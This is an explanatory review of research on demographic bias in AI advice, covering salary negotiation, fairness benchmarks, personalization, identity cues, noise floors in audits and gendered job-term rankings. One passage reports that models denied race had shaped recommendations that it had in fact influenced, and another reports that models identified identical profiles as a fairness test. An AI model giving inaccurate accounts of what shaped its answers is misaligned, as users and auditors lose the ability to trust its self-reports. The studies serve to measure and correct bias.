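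*Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations* (Bowles, Babcock and Lai, 2007), an influential source for this claim, reports four experiments. In the first, 119 university students read a résumé and interview notes for a male or female candidate who either had or had not tried to negotiate for more pay and benefits. In the second, participants played a senior manager and read a transcript in which a candidate either accepted the pay on offer or asked for more. In both, evaluators penalized women more than men for negotiating.

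The third experiment used videotaped interviews. Male evaluators again penalized women more than men, while female evaluators penalized everyone who negotiated. Women who negotiated met resistance because they seemed demanding and not nice. In the fourth experiment, participants took the candidate's place. Women were less inclined than men to negotiate with a male evaluator, apparently because they were more nervous, but there was no such difference with a female evaluator.

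Later evidence is mixed, and much of it addresses slightly different questions. A 2010 study by Amanatullah and Morris found that women ask for lower salaries when negotiating for themselves, but not for a friend, because they expect people to think badly of them. Mazei, Bear and colleagues closely repeated that study in *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*. FORRT's *Negotiating gender roles*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome of this 2026 re-test as mixed. The difference between negotiating for oneself and for a friend did not reappear, either in the backlash people expected or in the salaries they requested. This casts some doubt on the theory that women ask for less because they fear backlash, but it doesn't test whether employers actually penalize women.

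Women may also negotiate more than they used to. Bowles and colleagues cite a study of graduating students in which 7% of women and 57% of men tried to negotiate their first offer. HR Brew's *Women are more likely to negotiate than men* (2023) reports newer research, co-authored by psychologist Laura Kray, in which 54% of women and 44% of men finishing a business degree said they had negotiated. Among earlier graduates, women were also more likely than men to say they had negotiated, but they earned 22% less. According to the article's headline, employers say no to women more often. That fits the idea that women are penalized for negotiating, though a refused request is much less serious than a lost job offer.

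*Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men* (Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh, 2025), a laboratory study with real payments, found that women asked for less and were more accommodating. This led to lower pay but made an agreement more likely, so a woman who asks for less may be getting a better chance of a deal in return.

Suppose a woman can ask for a salary of $97,000 or $100,000. The higher request succeeds half the time and otherwise gets her the same salary as the lower one, so over one year it is worth about $1,500 more on average, before counting the risk that she loses the offer. Losing the offer would cost her $20,000, so the lower request is better only if asking for more raises that risk by over 7.5 percentage points. If she would keep the extra $3,000 a year for ten years, the risk would have to rise by over 75 points.

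The experiments by Bowles and colleagues don't show how large this risk is. Evaluators judged candidates in staged cases, with no real offer at stake. The experiments also compared women who negotiated with women who didn't, rather than women who asked for different amounts, such as $100,000 and $97,000. If the results support changing the advice at all, the change would be about whether or how to negotiate, not about asking for a few thousand dollars less.

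Still, there is a good case for mentioning the penalty, because advice that ignores how employers treat women is suited to men. The user will face the consequences if the employer reacts badly, and a well-informed friend would probably warn her.

The case against lowering the figure is that she would earn less because of other people's prejudice. If popular chatbots told all women to ask for less, employers would get used to lower requests from women, and the pay gap would become harder to close. If backlash justifies lowering the figure, a chatbot should also tell first-generation students to ask for less. PsyPost's *Lower class employees face greater professional backlash for negotiating their salaries* describes an experiment in which 1,133 human resources professionals rated a fictional male candidate as less cooperative if he negotiated, and the penalty was much larger if his résumé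 suggested a lower-class background. It is also unclear whether the penalty is the same for all women. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?*, a planned re-test of a 2012 study, lists conflicting earlier findings that Black women escape the backlash against dominant women, that they suffer the most of it, and that race makes no difference.

A model could also suggest the same figure but different negotiating tactics. Bowles and colleagues cite research in which women were as influential as men when they seemed friendly as well as competent, but doubt that warmth fully offsets the resistance to a demand for money. Telling a woman to be warm when she asks for a raise might get her a better result, but it also relies on a stereotype. Halevy, a researcher quoted by ScienceBlog, puts the responsibility on employers, saying that "encouraging women to be more ambitious is not enough."

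On this evidence, a model has good reason to tell a woman about the possible penalty and let her decide, but little reason to lower the figure it suggests without telling her.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on fairness in language models has wrongly treated almost any difference between groups as a fault. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But some differences are real or required by law. The US military draft has applied only to men. An American store that bans headgear can apply the ban to a job applicant's baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

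They call the ability to recognize such cases *difference awareness*, and built eight benchmarks to test it. Four concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or who could claim asylum. The other four concern values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another, or which groups affirmative action should help. Each benchmark has 1,000 questions for which the right answer singles out a group and 1,000 for which it does not. For every question, the model chooses one group, the other group, or no difference.

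Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first set for which the model picks the right group, and $W$ the number in the second set for which it wrongly singles one out. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

The first measure is how many real differences the model identifies. The second, contextual awareness, falls when the model also identifies differences where it should not. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on the first measure. A model that answers the first set of questions correctly but also singles out a group in every question of the second set scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

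Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Prompts meant to reduce bias, such as instructions not to rely on stereotypes, lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but say that neither sex was overrepresented when the prompt told it to be fair. Trying to reduce bias this way could therefore make some answers less accurate.

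The benchmarks are a limited guide to advice. The questions about values depend on contested views, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject one of the answer keys. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purposes. Four of the eight are specific to the United States, and none covers medical reasons for treating groups differently, which are among the clearest reasons for varying advice. Most of the questions are also about groups in general rather than requests from a user who belongs to one.

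Another objection is that the scores depend heavily on question format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 formats that varied, for example, whether the options had letters or numbers and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and topic, format accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness. That share is measured only against the variation between repeated runs, which may be small, so it does not mean that format matters more than the choice of model. But changing the format could also reorder the models, sometimes from one end of the ranking to the other, so it would be unwise to choose a model based on one such score.

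Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, accept that the scores are low but dispute the explanation. They propose that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. To test this, they had ten models decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering. On the four benchmarks about values, this method produced the best difference awareness of the five they compared in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on harmful assumptions rose from 17% to 42%.

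Unjustified distinctions also increased. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, but its accuracy over all the questions fell from 60% to 52%. These figures imply that it gave the right answer to only about 14% of the questions that called for equal treatment, down from 44%. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the experiment shows little about how they would do if they could reason before answering.

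Training a model to recognize real differences between groups can similarly teach it to talk about those groups in a prejudiced way. *DART* (2026) describes a method that raised a small Llama model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. The researchers noticed that the model's explanations became more harmful while its answers became more accurate, which they call harm drift. They had to add a repair stage to counter it.

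### Stereotype or personalization

*Personalization* means adapting an answer to what a model knows or infers about the user. It is hard to tell apart from stereotyping because in both cases the user's identity changes the answer.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, used about 120,000 invented requests to ask seven chatbot models for university and neighborhood recommendations. Some users stated their race, some hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning things associated with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers used government data to find what share of the students or residents at each recommended place were of the user's race.

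When users stated their race, the models mostly recommended places with a higher share of people of that race. References associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a very small one. White users were the exception, since they got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race. The default answer already suited them, so giving it to everyone would not have been neutral.

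When GPT-4o later said that race had influenced its choice, the neighborhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 35.6% Black. When it said race had no influence, the average was 15.9%, still more than the 12.5% for users who gave no hint of race. The other models showed the same pattern, with a detectable effect of race even when they denied one. Such a denial need not be a lie, because the model writes it afterwards and may have no reliable record of what shaped its earlier answer.

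Recommending a neighborhood with a higher share of Black residents isn't by itself worse advice. A Black student who asks for historically Black colleges would be badly served by a list that left them out. To show harm, we would need to know whether the recommended neighborhoods were also more expensive, further from work or otherwise less suitable. The study has better evidence of two other problems, narrower choices and stereotyped reasons. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black were home to only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When users stated their race, the explanations tended to stress science and technology programs for Asian students and agricultural programs for Black students.

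Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use a person's identity only when the person wants it to, and should always disclose doing so. But many users don't say whether they want this. Someone who mentions volunteering for a Black community group may be asking for a neighborhood with a large Black population, or may just be describing a hobby.

### The same answer for different people

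A model that ignores who is asking can also do harm. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions that contained no personal details. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated how safe each answer was from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for particular users whose profiles it could read. Professionals in health care and finance had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

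GPT-5's health answers averaged 5.1 when the judge knew nothing about the user. The same answers averaged 5.4 for users with low vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability. The pattern was similar for financial advice and for the other two models.

One profile was a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer was sensible for most people, but it told her to weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist, which could trigger a relapse. A warning for people with a history of disordered eating came only at the end.

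The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The judge's instructions allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, so up to half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. One of their two worked examples is debatable. A gig worker with $3,500 in card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides. With the debt at 20% interest and savings at 4%, that would cost him up to $47 a month. But the next step in the same answer is to pay off high-interest debt.

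In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. This reduced the difference between the two kinds of rating but did not remove it. For GPT-5's financial advice to highly vulnerable users, the average difference fell from 1.86 points to 0.75, and for Claude's health advice it fell from 2.22 to 1.44.

The context needed for good advice also carries demographic cues. A user who writes "I'm a single mother" reveals her gender as well as something about her budget, and a model may respond to a user with a history of anorexia as if that user were a young woman. A developer who removed all such details to prevent stereotyping would also remove the facts that make advice safe.

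The most useful facts are often not about demographic groups, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. For example, a model that has been given a user's debts has little need to infer them from her name. Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank 14 facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. Income, debt and savings were the top three for all four financial topics. Ethnicity and religion did not reach the top five for any of the eight topics, and gender did so for only two, both about health. Age reached the top five more often.

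### Asking, giving conditions and disclosing

A model that lacks an important fact can ask for it. One question about existing debts would have let the model tell the gig worker most of what they needed to know. But questions take time, and people may not want to reveal an illness or their immigration status to a chatbot. A model can also ask some groups more questions than others, which would be another form of unequal treatment.

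Conditional advice tells the user which facts would change the answer. Wang and colleagues point to a similar approach in translation. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify a gender, so a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Advice about weight loss could begin by saying that anyone who has had an eating disorder should not count calories or track their weight without medical help. A condition at the end of a long answer may come too late. Too many conditions make an answer hard to use, especially for people who have difficulty reading.

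If a model relies on an assumption about the user, it should say so in the answer. The denials Kantharuban and colleagues recorded suggest that asking the model afterwards is not enough. A developer could instead show which stored facts about the user were in the model's input, though that would not reveal how much each one affected the answer. Disclosing a bad assumption doesn't make it acceptable, but it lets the user correct it. In the salary example, the model could recommend $100,000 and explain that some employers react badly when women negotiate. It could add that $97,000 might be safer if she thinks this employer is one of them and can't risk losing the offer.

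## How an audit can mislead: identity signals and chance variation

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot tells Lakisha to ask for less money than Emily. Race could explain the gap, but the name may also have signaled Lakisha's age or social class to the model, and the model might have produced two different figures even if both users were called Emily. An auditor has to rule out both other explanations before attributing the gap to race.

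### Four ways to signal a group

Tonneau and colleagues compared four common identity cues. In one of their health questions, the user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. The table shows ways to signal that this user is Black, and what else the model may infer from each one.

| Cue | What the model receives | What else it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A stored note, "User is a Black male", then the question | An apparent wish for a tailored answer |
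| Name | A stored note, "User name is Tyrone", then the question | Class, age, religion, family origin |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", then the rest of the question | Region, formality, education |
| Conversation history | An earlier chat, for example about credit card debt, then the question | Topic, interests, income, length and tone |

Stated identity is the cleanest cue, because only a word or two changes between groups. It is also the least natural, and a model may take it as a request to tailor the answer to that identity. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, suggest this as a reason for the strong effect they found in seven models. They tested 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. The groups' results differed significantly in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in their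 own message, but in just one when a name appeared only in the developer's background instructions. Real conversation histories produced differences in nine, and another cue produced the same differences in only two of those nine.

Names are more natural but less precise signals of race. Besides hinting at social class, they vary in how strongly they signal race, according to research cited in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and medical triage. The three name lists that Tonneau and colleagues used show other problems. One list of Black women's names includes Hattie, Mamie and Minnie, which suggest an elderly woman, while another includes Jamyah and Taniyah, which suggest a much younger one. The white men's names include Binyomin and Shlomo, which suggest a particular religion, and Kacper and Patryk, which suggest a Polish family. An auditor who used one name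 per group could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of race.

A dialect cue changes the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues had a small OpenAI model translate their questions into African American English, and a native speaker then checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two. Many Black Americans don't speak the dialect, and some of its speakers aren't Black. The dialect also has no obvious white counterpart, so the researchers compared it with standard English, which people of any race may write.

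Conversation histories carry the most extra information. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 2026) added a new question to the end of real conversations from users who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Where three open models recommended significantly different salaries to different groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. The recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier chat, such as a job search or travel, predicted the advice better than the user's demographic traits did.

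The models may be unable to infer who wrote a conversation. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, predicted seven traits from each history, it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Topics could still produce a gap between groups if, say, men discussed job searches more often than women. The remedy would then be to stop old topics from affecting the model's answers to new questions, and hiding the user's gender would achieve little.

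### The same group under different cues

Tonneau and colleagues started with 14,440 questions about health, pay and legal rights, adapted from a set by Kearney, Binns and Gal. They added identity cues to make 14.8 million prompts and tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on them. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary in dollars.

For each question $i$, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the average answer:

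$$d_i = \bar{y}_i(\text{cue}) - \bar{y}_i(\text{no cue})$$

This gives a list of shifts for each cue and group, one per question. The correlation was then computed between pairs of lists. It is 1 if the shifts rise and fall together perfectly from question to question, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The shifts for Black and white users had an average correlation of about 0.98 under the same cue, while the shifts for users of the same race had an average correlation of only about 0.66 across different types of cue. On this measure, the type of cue mattered more than the group it signaled. The shifts produced by names and stated identities had a correlation of 0.84. Those produced by conversation histories correlated with those from other cues at about 0.7, and those produced by dialect correlated least, at 0.49.

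A correlation of 0.98 does not mean that Black and white users got equally good advice. Suppose a white name changes the recommended salary by +$1,000, −$500 and +$2,000 on three questions, and a Black name changes it by $0, −$1,500 and +$1,000. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the Black user is told a salary $1,000 lower every time. Correlation ignores any constant difference between the groups, so it can miss the directional bias an auditor is looking for.

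The exact correlations should also be read with caution. All the shifts for a question are measured from the same no-cue answers, which come from three runs of each open model and a single run of GPT-5.2. If those answers happen to be low, every cue will appear to raise them, so chance makes the shifts look more alike than they are. For each question, the researchers could average over 100 names per race from each list but had only one dialect version, so some of dialect's disagreement with the other cues may be noise. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, but both use the same shifts.

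Weeber and colleagues found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the results without subtracting a no-cue baseline. A senior engineer gets a higher figure than a junior clerk under any cue, which probably keeps the correlations high even when the cues lead to different conclusions about bias.

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each cue, in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues showed bias in opposite directions, and their 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values around each estimate) did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, the ratio ranged from 0.959 under one cue to 1.024 under another, so an auditor would report a bias against Black users or in their favor depending on which of the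 two cues they chose. The direction of gender bias also reversed between cues in eight of nine combinations.

A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, but the majority isn't necessarily right. Three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were lists of names, which helps explain why names seldom disagreed with the majority. Most of the gaps were also small. The ratio for GPT-5.2's salary advice was always between 0.999 and 1.018, so its largest racial gap was less than 2%.

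The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 recognized 99.3% of the Black users who stated their race, but only 9.7% of those who wrote in dialect and well under 1% of those with a conversation history. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect writer as Black, yet dialect raised its rate of "yes" answers by 4% and 8% in the two yes-or-no tasks and lowered its salary figures by 8%. The wording can evidently change the advice even if the model doesn't connect it with race when asked.

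### What earlier dialect studies found

Sociolinguists sometimes play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers, a method known as the matched guise. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. One tweet reads "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The model then completed a sentence about what a person who writes this way tends to be like, and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after each version. They also repeated the test with tweets that did not match in meaning, and none of the prompts in either test mentioned race.

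Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked to African American English most resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that Americans reported in a 1933 study. When a prompt named African Americans openly, GPT-4 used only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". When the prompt contained only the dialect, its strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". The researchers call the first kind of association overt and the second covert.

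The models associated the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect writers and 62.1% of the standard English writers. When the writer was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for dialect writers and 22.8% of the time for standard English writers.

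Training on human feedback seemed to improve only the overt stereotypes. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the overt adjectives averaged 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in its successor, GPT-3.5, which had it. The covert adjectives stayed near −1 in both. Developers who tested only with stated identities could easily have concluded that they had solved the problem.

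These models are now old, and the tasks were artificial. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so the models had no good reason for either verdict. The models were also judging the writers, not advising them. In the advice that Tonneau and colleagues collected, dialect sometimes helped the user and sometimes hurt them.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran a small follow-up on newer models in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They gave 15 pairs of sentences to Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini and asked about the writers. When Claude had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. The other two models showed little or no difference on this question.

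Another language model then scored all the answers for bias from 1 to 10. Claude's answers about dialect writers scored 2.03 points worse than its answers about standard writers. The gap was 1.19 points for Llama and 0.25 for Phi. The researchers also tried a multi-agent system, in which one model call wrote an answer, a second looked for stereotypes in it and a third revised it. This cut the gaps to 0.38 for Claude, 0.51 for Llama and −0.04 for Phi. Telling a single model to ignore dialect reduced Claude's gap but increased Llama's to 1.47.

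Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate the size of any of these effects reliably, and the scoring model may have stereotypes of its own. The pairs are also loosely matched. "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word, and one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't".

### The noise floor

Even a perfect cue would leave the problem of chance. The *noise floor* is how often a model changes its answer when the same input is simply run again. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no questions as Emily and the same questions as Lakisha, and 12% of the answers differ. The auditor then re-runs the questions under each name, and 9% of the answers change both times. Most of the 12% is evidently noise. (With only 100 questions, 12 changes against 9 could easily be chance altogether.)

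It is tempting to subtract and conclude that the name matters for 3% of questions. But Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that the difference has another meaning. Let $p$ be the probability of a "yes" to Emily on some question, and $q$ the probability of a "yes" to Lakisha. The chance that their answers differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

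The fraction is the average of the two noise floors, and the last term is the square of the name's effect. Because the effect is squared, a small one barely raises the flip rate. If a name moves a probability by 10 percentage points, the flip rate is only 1 percentage point above the average noise floor.

Several quite different situations could therefore produce 12% and 9%. Here are three, assuming that "yes" is the more helpful answer.

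| Effect of the name | Answers that differ | Better for Emily | Better for Lakisha |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 30 questions, Emily always gets a yes and Lakisha never does | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| On 120 questions, Emily gets a yes 75% of the time and Lakisha 25% | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| The same 120 questions, but half favor Emily and half favor Lakisha | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The flip rate measures *sensitivity*, meaning how often answers change in either direction, and it is the same in all three cases. Directional bias is a net 30 answers in Emily's favor in the first case, 60 in the second and none in the third. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend detecting it with the McNemar test, which ignores the answers that agree and tests whether the rest split evenly. In the first case, where the split is 75 to 45, the p-value is about 0.008. The test detects no bias in the third case, although the name strongly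 affects 120 answers. Detecting that effect would require running each question repeatedly under both names.

An auditor who measures chance variation by re-running only Emily's questions can miss a large gap. Suppose the model tells Emily to see a doctor half the time and Lakisha 90% of the time. Their answers will differ in 50% of pairs, but so will the answers from two runs of Emily's questions. The flip rate equals Emily's noise floor, so this comparison does not detect the 40-point gap.

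Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors in clinical agents, which are models that work through a patient's case in steps, from triage to prescribing. Their main agent, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, handled 16 invented cases ten times each with nothing changed. Its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models with the lowest and highest floors were almost the same size.

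In a pilot, they changed the patient's description and counted how many of 24 decisions changed. For a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, six did. That might have looked like a finding if they had not also repeated the original description, word for word, and seen five decisions change. (They later found a stray rewording in the baseline prompts, so even these counts are suspect.)

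Developers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer never changed a decision, but a model running on a company's servers still did so in 2.3% of comparisons. If the public version of a chatbot uses a higher temperature, a test at zero doesn't measure what users will experience. At zero, a shift in the probability of a "yes" from 49% to 51% can turn every "no" into a "yes".

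### A preregistered test of hiring, lending and triage

Audits of how models judge job applicants disagree about which groups the models favor. Martin Lukk proposed in 2026 that the results depend on whether models rate applicants individually or rank them against each other. When judging requests for charitable aid, the same models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some minority applicants when they ranked requests side by side.

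In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. They used 12 profiles per field and gave each one 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the profiles from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four.

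The reversal did not appear. None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant and is less strict than Bonferroni. The closest thing to a gap favored Black applicants, whose ratings were about 0.05 points higher in both hiring and lending, roughly half the advantage Lukk found.

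A null result means little unless the audit could have detected a gap. To check whether theirs could, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. After seeing the first results, they also collected more hiring data, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in the ranking. The largest penalty in Lukk's study was bigger, at 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

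List order affected the rankings about as much as identity did. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049, though the data do not show which effect is really larger. An auditor who always listed Emily above Lakisha could mistake the effect of order for racial bias. The models' treatment of each group did not detectably differ between rating and ranking.

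Side-by-side tests of otherwise identical profiles were useless. When four profiles differed only in one detail (the name, a hobby or a neighborhood), the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix profiles of different quality and balance the names across them.

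The researchers also nearly mistook a scheduling flaw for serious discrimination. In a check with reworded instructions, the flaw put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 3.01 points, while those with white names averaged 3.43. The same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. The gap vanished once they accounted for the difference in application strength.

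These findings concern judgments about applicants, so they don't show that advice to users is free of bias. The models also mostly answered without reasoning first, and a name was the only cue to each applicant's identity.

### What a credible audit reports

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call for audits with several names per group and a published noise floor. Together with the other studies, this suggests that an audit of advice should report at least:

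- results for several names per group, chosen so that age, class and religion don't all point the same way;
- separate results for several cues, including one that real users often supply, and the range across cues as well as any average;
- repeated runs under every cue compared, at the settings that users get, with a noise floor for each kind of question;
- the direction of each gap, the number of tests and the correction used;
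- the smallest gap that the audit could have detected.

The smallest gap an audit can reliably detect is commonly defined as the gap it would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between groups. If salary recommendations have a standard deviation of $10,000, that gap is about $4,000 with 100 answers per group and about $1,250 with 1,000 answers per group.

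## Advice without a single right answer: pay, careers, money and relationships

There is no single right answer to what salary to request, how much of one's savings to put into stocks, or what to do after a fight with a partner. Audit results on such questions depend heavily on how much each user has told the model, because the model guesses the rest.

### What salary to request

Born and colleagues ran two studies with 86,000 queries in total. In the first, they adapted questions that mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each user stated a gender, an age of 35 or 45, and one of three management or consulting jobs. Across 6,000 queries, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average, and men got the higher figure in all six combinations of age and job.

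The second study used names and 80,000 queries, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Men's figures were $5,820 higher on average, but the gap varied widely between models. It was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The average gap is larger with a name than with an outright statement of gender mainly because of Claude, which accounts for about two-thirds of the $5,820. The other three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama) have an average gap of about $2,450, almost the same as the gap with stated gender. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same in every model, than on the average.

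The models also suggested wider salary ranges to men. Claude's spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret the wider ranges as more room to negotiate, but part of the difference may follow from the higher targets, since a range of plus or minus 20% is wider around a larger number.

The direction is not universal. Kearney, Binns and Gal found that models recommended higher salaries to women.

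### Which terms to negotiate first

A model's advice also influences which parts of a job offer besides salary a candidate brings up. In the first study, Born and colleagues extracted every employment term from the models' answers. Common terms, such as health insurance and retirement benefits, came up about equally often for both sexes, but less common ones did not. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

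Shares like these can mislead if a term is rare, because 80% could mean 8 mentions out of 10 or 800 out of 1,000. The second study avoided this problem by having every model rank the same 25 terms by importance. It reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a model puts remote work among the top five terms for 30% of men. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.32 means the odds for women are 2.32 times as high, or about 0.99, which is a probability of about 50%. A ratio below 1 means the term tends to rank higher for men. With a ratio of 0.61, a term that made the top five for 50% of men would do so for 38% of women.

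| Employment term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programs showed no significant difference. The 24 differences are not independent, because one term can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Born and colleagues describe many of the effects as modest.

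The pattern across the terms is more informative. The researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional breadwinner or caregiver role, on a scale from −10 (breadwinner) to +10 (caregiver). These ratings had a correlation of −0.71 with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women, so the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favor it for men. With only 25 terms, the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to −0.45), but random differences would be very unlikely to correlate this strongly with the ratings.

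The correlation doesn't prove that the models applied a stereotype, because more women than men may want flexible hours and the models could be predicting that preference. Born and colleagues reply that the users had said nothing about children or about what they wanted, and that an average for women is weak evidence of what one particular woman wants. They also cite research in which the difference between men's and women's stated preferences shrank once people considered the long-term cost in pay. The same advice fails men who would like parental leave, since it tends to rank leave lower for men.

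### Why a skewed agenda is hard to notice

A woman who doubts a salary figure can check it against job advertisements, pay surveys or a colleague's salary, but she has no similar way to check whether parental leave should rank second or tenth.

Employers can also miss the effect. Many have formal pay scales and some have to publish salary ranges, but they often settle terms such as remote work and visible assignments case by case. A company could pay men and women the same salary and still give most of the stock to men because they asked for it.

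Such an omission can cost more than a low salary target. If an employer would add $8,000 a year in stock for any candidate who asked, a woman who never asks loses more than the average salary gap of $5,820, even if she negotiates her salary perfectly. Born and colleagues did not study how users respond to the advice, so they cannot say how often this happens. Many candidates would presumably think to ask for stock without a chatbot's help.

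### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no bias when models answered exam questions as different characters, but more when the identity belonged to the user. In one test, the user stated their sex, gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. This leniency gives women worse help, because more of their mistakes go uncorrected.

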